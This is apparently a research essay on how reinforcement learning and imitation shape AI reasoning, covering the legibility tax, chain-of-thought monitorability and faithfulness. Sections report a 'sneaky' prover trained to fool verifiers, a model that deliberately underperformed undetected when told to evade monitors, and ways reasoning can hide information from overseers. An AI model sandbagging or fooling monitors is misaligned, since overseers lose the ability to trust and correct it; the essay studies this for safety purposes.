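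*DeepSeek-R1* also gives scores for the stages in between, and for other tests.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

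R1-Zero did better on the olympiad and the science questions, and R1 did better on programming. Neither result tests DeepSeek's suspicion, because R1's first examples contained methods that R1-Zero had found through outcome training, not human methods. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people rewrite some in a conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results.

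R1-Zero wasn't free of human methods either. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek thinks this training let the model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then improve. Some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started with only the rules of Go.

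The two models' training differed in other ways too. R1 received an extra reward for keeping to one language. It was then trained on about 800,000 more examples, 600,000 of them on reasoning, and went through a second round of reinforcement learning that included general tasks and learned graders. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered its scores.

The model that scored 59.0 per cent in the table started from the same base model as R1-Zero. That base model scored 15.6 per cent before training, so a few thousand examples took it most of the way to R1-Zero's level. DeepSeek calls the result a partial degradation compared with R1-Zero, but it doesn't show that the examples damaged the model. To find out whether human methods limit what a model can reach, a developer would have to give human-written solutions to only one of two copies of a base model, then train both with identical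 reinforcement learning.

### A starting point or a constant pull

A robot that first copies recordings of people walking, and then earns reward only for speed, starts with the habit of a human gait but can drop it if another gait is faster. If the robot also earns a bonus at every moment for matching the recordings, matching them becomes part of its goal, and it will keep the human gait unless the gain in speed is worth more than the bonus. Style marks in ski jumping worked like this bonus.

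Many language models train under a pull of this kind. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the version that began the reinforcement learning. The learner then maximises

average reward − β × D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the pull. If the reference model learned from human examples, the penalty keeps pulling the learner back towards them.

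We can work out how strong the pull must be to cause lock-in. Under the policy that maximises this quantity, the odds of choosing one method over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first method's average reward minus the second's. In the two-method example, Δ is 0.15 in favour of the better, unfamiliar method. Suppose the reference model uses that method once in 10,000 attempts. If β is 0.1, the odds grow only about 4.5 times, so the learner still uses the better method less than once in 2,000 attempts, however long it trains. If β is 0.01, the odds grow about 3.3 million times, and the learner uses it in more than 99 per cent of attempts. The learner uses the two methods equally often when β is about 0.016.

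DeepSeek set β at 0.001, which makes the penalty for departing from the reference model very weak by this measure. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the learner every 400 steps, partly to give the learner more room to explore. With these replacements, the penalty slows the learner's departure from the original model but doesn't permanently limit it. Even if β is 0.1, the odds of using the better method can grow another 4.5 times after each replacement. If training reaches the best policy each time, the learner uses the better method in 78 per cent of attempts by the seventh round.

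This calculation leaves out exploration. Starting from human methods can still make the better method so unlikely that the learner never tries it.

### New methods, or old ones used more reliably?

Whether a learner can escape its starting habits depends on which methods outcome training can find. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches language models new methods or only makes them use their existing good methods more often.

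The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 2 per cent of attempts, while a trained model always solves half the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 50 per cent of the problems and the base model solves 2 per cent. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 92 per cent and the trained model still solves 50 per cent.

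Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's right answers to the 25 hardest school problems it could solve and found valid reasoning for 24.

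So outcome training can narrow a model's range even when no one rewards particular steps, because the model increasingly repeats what has worked instead of trying other approaches.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in a solution outcome training makes the difference. On 120 AIME problems, a small base model was right in 10.0 per cent of attempts and its outcome-trained version in 19.3 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This replaced about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model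 alone solved 61.4 per cent, so the combination kept more of the base model's range.

These results suggest that the base model already had most of the ability it needed. But 4 per cent of a long solution is about 250 tokens, and one early choice can change everything after it, so a model could change its method completely by changing a few decisions. The combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

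The best evidence that outcome training can go further comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned a puzzle game about sorting robots into an invented programming language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, the base model never wrote a working program in 128 attempts. Rewarding only programs that passed every test case taught it nothing, because every attempt earned zero. The model improved a little when it got credit for each test case passed, but then it stalled.

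They then combined the two schemes, using partial credit to get the model started before switching to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1 per cent of the model's programs worked. Then its success rate suddenly climbed, and the finished model solved all the puzzles in the test set. Nobody had shown it a solution or told it which steps to take. Partial credit helped here for the same reason as in the score-out-of-ten task.

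The two findings are easier to reconcile if we compare the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues gave base models up to 1,024 attempts at a problem in their main tests. The puzzle-solving model made about 345,000 attempts across all its training problems in those 450 steps alone. Training can reinforce a solution so rare that a test of the base model would almost certainly miss it. Whether such a solution counts as new partly depends on how we define "new", but the learner needs some success to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary outcome training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains, which fits the failure of the all-or-nothing reward.

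The answer also varies by task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on one category of tasks for tool-using agents, the base model was slightly better on a single attempt, at 36.3 per cent against 33.5, but the trained model led by four points with 64 attempts. This is the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern. Factual recall does follow their pattern. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the trained models' advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. Zhu and colleagues found that trained models kept their lead on deductive puzzles through 128 attempts, while the base model nearly caught up on inductive ones. As noted earlier, though, their test would have missed an unfamiliar method.

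*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that new abilities could arise when a model that can already solve the parts of a problem learns, through outcome training, to combine them into a chain of reasoning it did not produce before. This would explain why, in another set of programming tasks, Sun and colleagues' trained models coped with combinations of familiar skills but still struggled when a task called for an unconventional idea, which is what matters most for escaping lock-in.

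### When examples raise or lower the final result

Examples help most when a model would otherwise almost never succeed. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes a base model that followed its task so poorly that reinforcement learning hardly worked until the model had studied examples. A little guidance may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guided the model on a small number of problems at the edge of its ability. The model then produced some successes for reinforcement learning to build on, and its score with 256 attempts improved more consistently than under ordinary outcome training.

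Examples also help when the teacher has a better method than the learner is likely to find. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained only to copy R1's solutions scored 72.6 per cent. Yue and colleagues also found that copying a stronger model could extend the range of problems a model could solve. A learner with less capacity to explore has more to gain from being shown a method, as with the novices who learned the backhanded pitch from a demonstration.

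*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that training on human-written solutions led to much lower accuracy than training on the output of reasoning models, even when people had carefully written out their thinking. One reason may be that people leave out the checking and backtracking, so the model has no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

Another reason may be that human wording is unfamiliar to the model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a model could learn more from model-written reasoning that ended in wrong answers than from correct human solutions. Rewording the human solutions to sound more like the model improved the results. Rewording leaves the method much the same, so some of the disadvantage must come from the wording.

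Too much training on examples can limit later improvement. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents learning to navigate screens went through a set of demonstrations between one and five times before reinforcement learning. The agent that went through them once started reinforcement learning with lower rewards but finished with the highest, probably because it was not yet fixed on the demonstrators' way of doing the task. In *PriFT* (2026), a training method similarly gave a model a stronger start but smaller gains from reinforcement learning, especially when the model had 16 attempts at each problem.

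Training on examples for longer is sometimes better, however. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models' gains from reinforcement learning jumped only after about 2,000 steps of training on examples, and the models could still improve after many more steps. They first had to learn the separate skills that reinforcement learning would later combine, whereas the screen-navigation agents apparently learned enough from one pass.

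A developer can't tell which case applies by testing a model right after it has trained on the examples. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that high scores at that point do not reliably predict the gains from reinforcement learning, partly because simple or uniform examples can inflate the scores. Practice scores mislead coaches in much the same way. To choose between two sets of examples, developers have to train a model on each, put both models through reinforcement learning, and compare the finished models.

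## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but that its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Making such reasoning readable may reduce accuracy. To isolate any loss, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training rewarded readability.

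### Forty-five seconds to check a solution

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close to this with OpenAI models and school mathematics problems. The starting model had been trained on human-written solutions, and its own were easy to follow. The researchers first rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

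The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. People could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models to keep the solutions readable. The *prover* writes solutions, and the much smaller *verifier* estimates whether each one is correct. In every round, the researchers trained a verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, then trained the prover against it. They told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that did. The next verifier learned from those incorrect solutions, so it was harder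 to fool.

After training, the helpful prover was substantially more accurate than the starting model, and people could check both models' solutions equally well. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this trade-off a legibility tax.

The gap measures the accuracy lost with this training method, which may be more than readability itself requires. One network played both roles, and its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it was also learning to be sneaky. The reward also put a high verifier score ahead of correctness, because the prover got −1 for any solution scored below its batch's average, even a correct one. In the two-method example, if the verifier scored the unfamiliar method lower, the prover would get −1 for using it, whether or not it worked. This may rarely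 have mattered on school problems, which have standard solutions, but it could cause lock-in on harder ones.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked in much the same way with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, the prover was weak and hard to read. With one as large as the prover, it was accurate but still hard to read. A verifier seems to be useful when it is weak enough to need a clear explanation but strong enough to follow one.

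The verifier in this experiment scored whole solutions rather than individual steps, and its training labels showed only whether the final answer was right. The tax is therefore the capability lost by making reasoning checkable, and we can't infer from it how much would be lost by supervising each step.

### A reward for keeping to one language

To keep R1's chain of thought in one language, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of its words in that language. If a right answer adds 1 point, writing a tenth of the words in another language lowers the reward by 0.1. Switching languages that much therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points.

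DeepSeek tested this language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training, but it kept to one language when the reward was added. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the reasoning easier to read.

The loss in capability was small, but the language reward didn't require the reasoning to make sense, and nonsense in perfect English would earn the full reward. The model had also trained on readable examples before the test. The result doesn't show how much capability a model like R1-Zero would lose if it were made readable from the start.

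### Does strange wording do useful work?

OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. Removing such wording would make a model less capable if the wording helps it solve problems, but not if it is just a by-product of training. Researchers argued in online forums in 2026 about which explanation is right.

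One researcher found that DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations often saved no tokens, which counts against the idea that models are inventing a compressed language. The idea rests on an incentive in training. Developers often penalise long reasoning because it costs more to run, so a model that could pack more into each word would earn more reward. V3.2's training included such a penalty, and the model did drop verbs and spaces and abbreviate names as its solutions went on. But "Dg" takes up two tokens, one more than "Dog", and a passage full of abbreviations came to 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out.

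The model also wrote a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, which is an easy mistake to make when typing on a phonetic keyboard. The model doesn't type, so it probably picked up such mistakes, and the shorthand, from people's hurried notes.

This is good evidence against a compressed language in V3.2, but it doesn't explain o3. In its reasoning, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as ordinary web pages do, and more often on science questions than in tests of whether it would scheme. Some researchers attribute this to drift. Training on final answers doesn't keep words tied to their usual meanings, so a model's usage can change until other people can't follow it. The words might still mean something to the model, even if they are no more efficient than English.

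Others blame a poorly constrained training process. They point out that Gemini, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models write in much more ordinary English, although some are more capable than o3. Later evidence partly supports both views. Before its safety training, o3 already used words in unusual senses but rarely fell into loops of repeated nonsense. The loops therefore seem to come from the safety training, which worked directly on the reasoning text, rather than from pressure to solve harder problems.

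Comparisons between model families would be more informative if developers said exactly what training pressure they had applied to the reasoning. According to accounts in the dispute, Anthropic trained directly on reasoning text in its earlier Claude models and stopped with Claude 4.5. But training for the later models began with copying reasoning from the earlier ones, and the reasoning of several recent models accidentally reached the grader in some training episodes. Claude's clear English could be left over from that supervision. Outsiders don't know what pressure the developers of Gemini and Grok applied.

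R1-Zero is a better test because DeepSeek put so little pressure on how it wrote. Its reasoning became harder to read, which supports the idea that some drift happens by default. But people who have read both models' reasoning say R1-Zero's is still much easier to follow than o3's, so o3's degree of strangeness doesn't seem necessary for capability.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an experiment that rewarded a model with 1.5 billion parameters both for solving competition problems and for reasoning that another model rated as unreadable. When the rater was weak, the trained model wrote nonsense and then solved the problem in ordinary English. When the rater was stronger, the trained model wrote much the same nonsense for every problem and did little better than with no reasoning at all. Training ran for up to 4,000 steps, or about 4 million solutions, but unreadable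 reasoning never came close to matching the performance of very short readable reasoning.

Giving up readability therefore reduced this model's performance. But the model had learned from human text, and it may never have produced a useful private code for the reward to reinforce. A larger model with more training might produce one.

### Which models are easiest to follow?

A model's reasoning can be clearly written and still leave out an essential step. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores both legibility and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

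Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested how useful a model's reasoning is to weaker models. They took about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models and had two much weaker models try to finish each problem from progressively longer openings of the text. They ranked the original model higher the more often the weak models succeeded across these openings.

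GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked 11th in usefulness to weak models. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third, so Roytburg and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude in their abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness, but the models' overall rankings imply a weaker one, about −0.17, which could easily be chance. A ranking like this also can't measure a legibility tax, because the models differ in many ways besides readability.

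The usefulness of reasoning was more closely correlated with its length (0.68) than with accuracy. One drawback of helpful reasoning may therefore be that it requires generating more text. One model in the comparison averaged 686 tokens per solution, while another averaged 5,716.

More useful reasoning was also easier to check, at least in mathematics. The researchers had weak models look for wrong solutions and scored these checkers on a scale where 1 means catching every wrong solution with no false alarms. On problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, they averaged 0.85 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. On science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the checkers didn't know the science. Scores from a process reward model were almost unrelated to usefulness, so rewarding valid steps won't necessarily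 make them easier for a weaker reader to use.

OpenAI has measured *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose several kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's answer.

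OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitorability rose at first in two large reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. This counts against the idea that training for results inevitably makes reasoning uninformative, although there were only two runs and larger ones might turn out differently.

OpenAI also found that a small model that reasons at length can be nearly as capable as a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the small model this way takes more computation and may lose a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Unlike the gap that Kirchner and colleagues found, this tax arises without any change to how the models are trained.

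### Readable but unfaithful

Perfectly readable reasoning can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer, just as good catchers give clear but wrong accounts of where they look. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this can happen, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint that changes the answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it.
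- The model needs to write something in order to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance suffers as it should.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. If accuracy falls when researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, the exact wording was doing hidden work.

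*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* provides evidence that text can help a model without describing anything. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 77 per cent of a set of competition problems without writing any reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question raised its score by about 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so they presumably helped by giving the model more opportunity to compute.

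A Google DeepMind team argues in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that reasoning text is often unfaithful on easy tasks, because the model doesn't need it to get the answer, but should be informative on hard tasks, where the model can't succeed without writing its reasoning down. If that is right, whether a model needs its written reasoning is better evidence of faithfulness than how readable the reasoning is.

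Neat reasoning may even be a bad sign. Bronson Schoen of Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that messy, jargon-laden reasoning can be a better sign. Schoen worries that as a model's real incentives move away from its stated values, it rationalises more and gets better at fooling monitors. Rewarding reasoning that looks honest is not a simple fix, because direct training pressure on the text can make it less informative.

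### Reasoning that is never written down

The argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning depends on how much the model can do without writing. Researchers measure this by how long the tasks take people, using the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could do tasks that take people about three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics.

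These figures are rough because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, so the researchers added 10 imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate for short-answer tasks rises from 19 minutes to two and a half hours. But the improvement is also obvious in the raw scores. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 1 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles and Astra solved 55 per cent.

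Astra's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", in which the model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. This saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning unwritten. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report.

Astra is also significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes and reports that Astra is better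 aligned than Sol overall.

Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible. A developer that tracked only readability would have missed the change.

Keeping reasoning readable is likely to sacrifice more efficiency as models get better at reasoning silently. If a model can do half an hour's work without writing, a developer who insists on written reasoning makes it produce text it no longer needs. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model, according to TNW (2026). OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability and released it anyway, which suggests that developers will not always give up capability for monitorability.

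### Checkable without being readable

People can sometimes trust reasoning that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

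At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need more than 20 years to read those 17 million lines. A version released five days after the first has 76,000 lines, which the same person could read in about five weeks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so the shorter one is no more certain to be correct, though it is far more readable.

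The program that checks a Lean proof is much simpler than the model that found the proof. It applies fixed rules, so sounding plausible doesn't help a wrong proof pass, as it helped the sneaky prover's solutions get past Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers. The checker accepts any valid method, however strange, so it doesn't push the model toward familiar ones. People still have to read the statement to make sure it's the one they wanted proved.

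Formal proof works only when someone can state the goal exactly and the solver can write every step in a formal language. There is no formal statement of what makes a loan decision fair or a policy wise. A proof also verifies only the result and doesn't show why the model chose one approach over another.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the legibility tax, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the reader. They suggest training one model to solve problems in whatever way works best, and another to rewrite its working so that people can check it. The first model would then lose no accuracy to readability, though the translation would take extra work.

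DeepSeek did something similar with R1 when it applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

Some answers may have no readable explanation. Chess programs use endgame tables, which record the result of best play for every position with only a few pieces left. A table can show that a move wins even when grandmasters can't see why, and there may be no general principle to find, only an enormous number of variations. A rule of thumb could serve as an explanation, but it would fail in some positions. A developer who accepted only moves with a short explanation would have to reject some winning moves.

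A translator could also learn to persuade without being right. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over successive rounds, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. Any reward for convincing explanations needs a separate check on whether the answers are correct.

Whether an explanation written after the fact is adequate depends on its purpose. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it, so the published argument can differ from the original working. But someone refused a loan may want to know whether nationality affected the decision, and a justification written afterwards could leave that out even if every sentence in it were true.

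Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their study for this reason. A summary can help a user check an answer, but an investigator who wants to know why the model gave it needs the original text, even if it is messy.

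## How far does the comparison between people and models hold?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words and tested whether AI models also do worse on them when asked to reason step by step. On three of the six, most models did.

The researchers changed only the prompt and did not train the models, so they measured the effect of writing out steps, which may differ from the effect of being rewarded for them.

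### Where reasoning made models worse

One task used invented grammars, which allow letters to follow each other only in certain orders. Each model saw 15 strings that obeyed a grammar and had to decide whether a new string did too. People can learn to do this without being able to explain how, and some experiments found that trying to work out the rules in words makes them worse at it. GPT-4o was right 87.5 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 64.4 per cent when it reasoned first; guessing would give 50 per cent. Seven of the eight models tested both ways did worse with reasoning, but only GPT-4o lost 10 percentage points or more.

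The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points, compares GPT-4o answering without reasoning first with a different model, o1-preview, which always reasons. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) warns that such comparisons mix up the effects of reasoning and training. But GPT-4o's own accuracy fell from 94 to about 63 per cent when it reasoned, so the change of model probably explains little of this gap.

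Another task was based on the original verbal overshadowing experiment, which used a bank robber's face. The models had to match a face to the same person among five faces that all fitted one description. All six models did worse with reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8 to 94.8. Two of the others scored below chance even without reasoning, so their drops are weak evidence that reasoning hurts performance.

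In the third task, models learned labels for ten vehicles by guessing and getting feedback. A simple rule gave the right label for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get all ten right when it answered immediately. With reasoning it needed 12.5, and it often stayed at eight out of ten until the researchers stopped it after 15 passes. This resembles lock-in, because the model kept using a workable rule instead of switching to a better method. But nobody had rewarded the rule, and the harm disappeared when the researchers used a prompt with a firm instruction to match licence plates.

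### Where the human pattern did not carry over

People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of statements, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on this task from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent, although the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by four or five points. The people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of text about it.

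People also make worse choices between flats when they deliberate after seeing dozens of facts for a few seconds each, but a model can reread all the facts while it reasons. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81 to 95 per cent on the easiest choices, and GPT-4o changed little on the harder ones. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

The last task is to work out how much water to put in a glass so that it spills at the same angle as another. People do better if they imagine tilting the glasses than if they reason in words. Reasoning did not significantly change the performance of any of the five models, which have no physical experience of handling glasses. But with only 100 problems, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

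Liu and colleagues attribute these mismatches to differences in knowledge, memory and experience. They concede that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever made them hard for people. Even so, the human studies were a useful guide to where reasoning harms models. Averaged across all six tasks, reasoning did more harm than in any of 100,000 random samples from an earlier collection of comparisons.

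### Do newer models show the same pattern?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) later gave 16 models a related task in *The Curse of CoT*, using puzzles that required finding a pattern from a few examples. The models were right 5.1 percentage points more often when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first. Three models trained to reason at length did no better overall than ordinary models answering directly, although they wrote about 40 times as much.

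Some studies compare the same model's performance with different amounts of reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on tasks about the letters in a string from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent, but made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped with questions about what someone really meant, but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

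*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) reports the closest recent parallel to verbal overshadowing. Zhang asked models about the positions of objects in pictures and let them write out their reasoning. Zhang then replaced each picture with its mirror image, which reversed the right answer, but left the written reasoning unchanged. On a scale where 100 means that the answer always follows the picture, seven small open models averaged 69.6 when they answered directly and 3.4 when given their earlier reasoning. For example, a model that had written that a cup was on the left almost always answered "left", even after the picture was flipped.

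Reasoning did not significantly harm any of the six commercial models on a harder set of pictures. In a similar test with swapped pictures, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture rather than their own text. The other three commercial models followed their text, but Zhang had turned their reasoning off when asking for the final answer, which may explain the difference.

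Another complication is that the best models often reason out of sight before giving a "direct" answer. At its lowest setting, Astra reasoned this way on only 29 per cent of the hard questions, and it still did slightly better when it reasoned in writing. So the harm found in earlier models isn't inevitable, at least for simple questions about pictures.

### A rule that helps and a rule that doesn't

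Instructions can also help people on one task and do nothing on another. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, had 58 students sort discs into two categories by the thickness and tilt of their stripes. For some students, a disc belonged in category A if its stripes were thick and tilted. For the others, the stripes had to be "more thick than tilted", which requires combining the two features into one judgement.

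The researchers told the rule to about half the students in each group and reminded them of it after every mistake. All the students found out after each disc whether they had been right. The table gives their accuracy over the last 50 of 600 discs.

| Rule for category A | Told the rule | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Thick and tilted | 81.6% | 65.1% |
| More thick than tilted | 79.9% | 80.0% |

The first rule helped because students seldom found it on their own. By the end, 13 of the 14 students who knew it were using a two-part rule, compared with 3 of the 13 who didn't. People tend to start with rules about a single feature, so students missed the rule partly because they didn't explore further, and instruction fixed that.

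The second rule is just as accurate, and a robot that could measure thickness and angle could follow it perfectly. But people have no common scale on which to compare the two. Most students learned to combine the features through practice, whether or not they knew the rule.

The pandemic cut the study short. Each condition had only 13 to 16 students, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of the second rule in either direction. Rosedahl and colleagues also expect instruction to help more in real tasks. For example, a trainee radiologist can start with the rule that five or more calcium deposits in a cubic centimetre need further examination, and then learn subtler signs through practice.

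### Is it the task or the learner?

These results suggest that the kind of task may matter more than whether the learner is a person or a model. Students gained about 16 points from a rule in one task and nothing in the other. GPT-4o lost 23 points by reasoning about grammars and gained 41 by reasoning about contradictions. So we can't say in general that explicit steps help models and hinder people, or the reverse.

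But whether a task suits explicit steps also depends on what the learner can do. Zheng and colleagues' puzzles all had rules that someone could state exactly, yet the models did worse when they reasoned, partly because they often inferred the wrong rule. They were better at applying the right rule when the researchers supplied it. Similarly, when Zhang replaced models' first statements about a picture with true ones, five of the six models were 14 to 35 points more accurate than when they answered directly.

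Explicit steps seem to help when they are correct and the learner can use them. School mathematics usually meets both conditions, and most experiments on rewarding reasoning steps have used mathematics. Their good results may not extend to tasks such as recognising a face, where even a careful description leaves out much of what matters.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, show how a prediction based on people can succeed for the wrong reason. Psychologists think that many stereotypes come from automatically learned associations between words, and Liu and colleagues had found that reasoning disrupts a similar kind of learning. Apsel and Jones therefore predicted that reasoning would reduce bias when models paired words with social groups. Bias fell from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1, on a scale where 1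 is the strongest bias, but barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Associations unrelated to social groups didn't weaken in the same way, though they should have if reasoning disrupted learned associations in general.

### Four differences between the learners

Thinking about rules uses working memory that a golfer may need for the stroke, so telling the golfer to stop may free up capacity. Stopping a model from writing reduces its capacity instead, because writing can be part of how it computes. The network usually does a limited amount of work for each word, but it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and build on it.

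Text can still interfere with a model's work. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets between the examples and the answer, and accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. In Zhang's study, meaningless filler made little difference to models' answers to questions about pictures, so the harm there came from the content of what the models had written.

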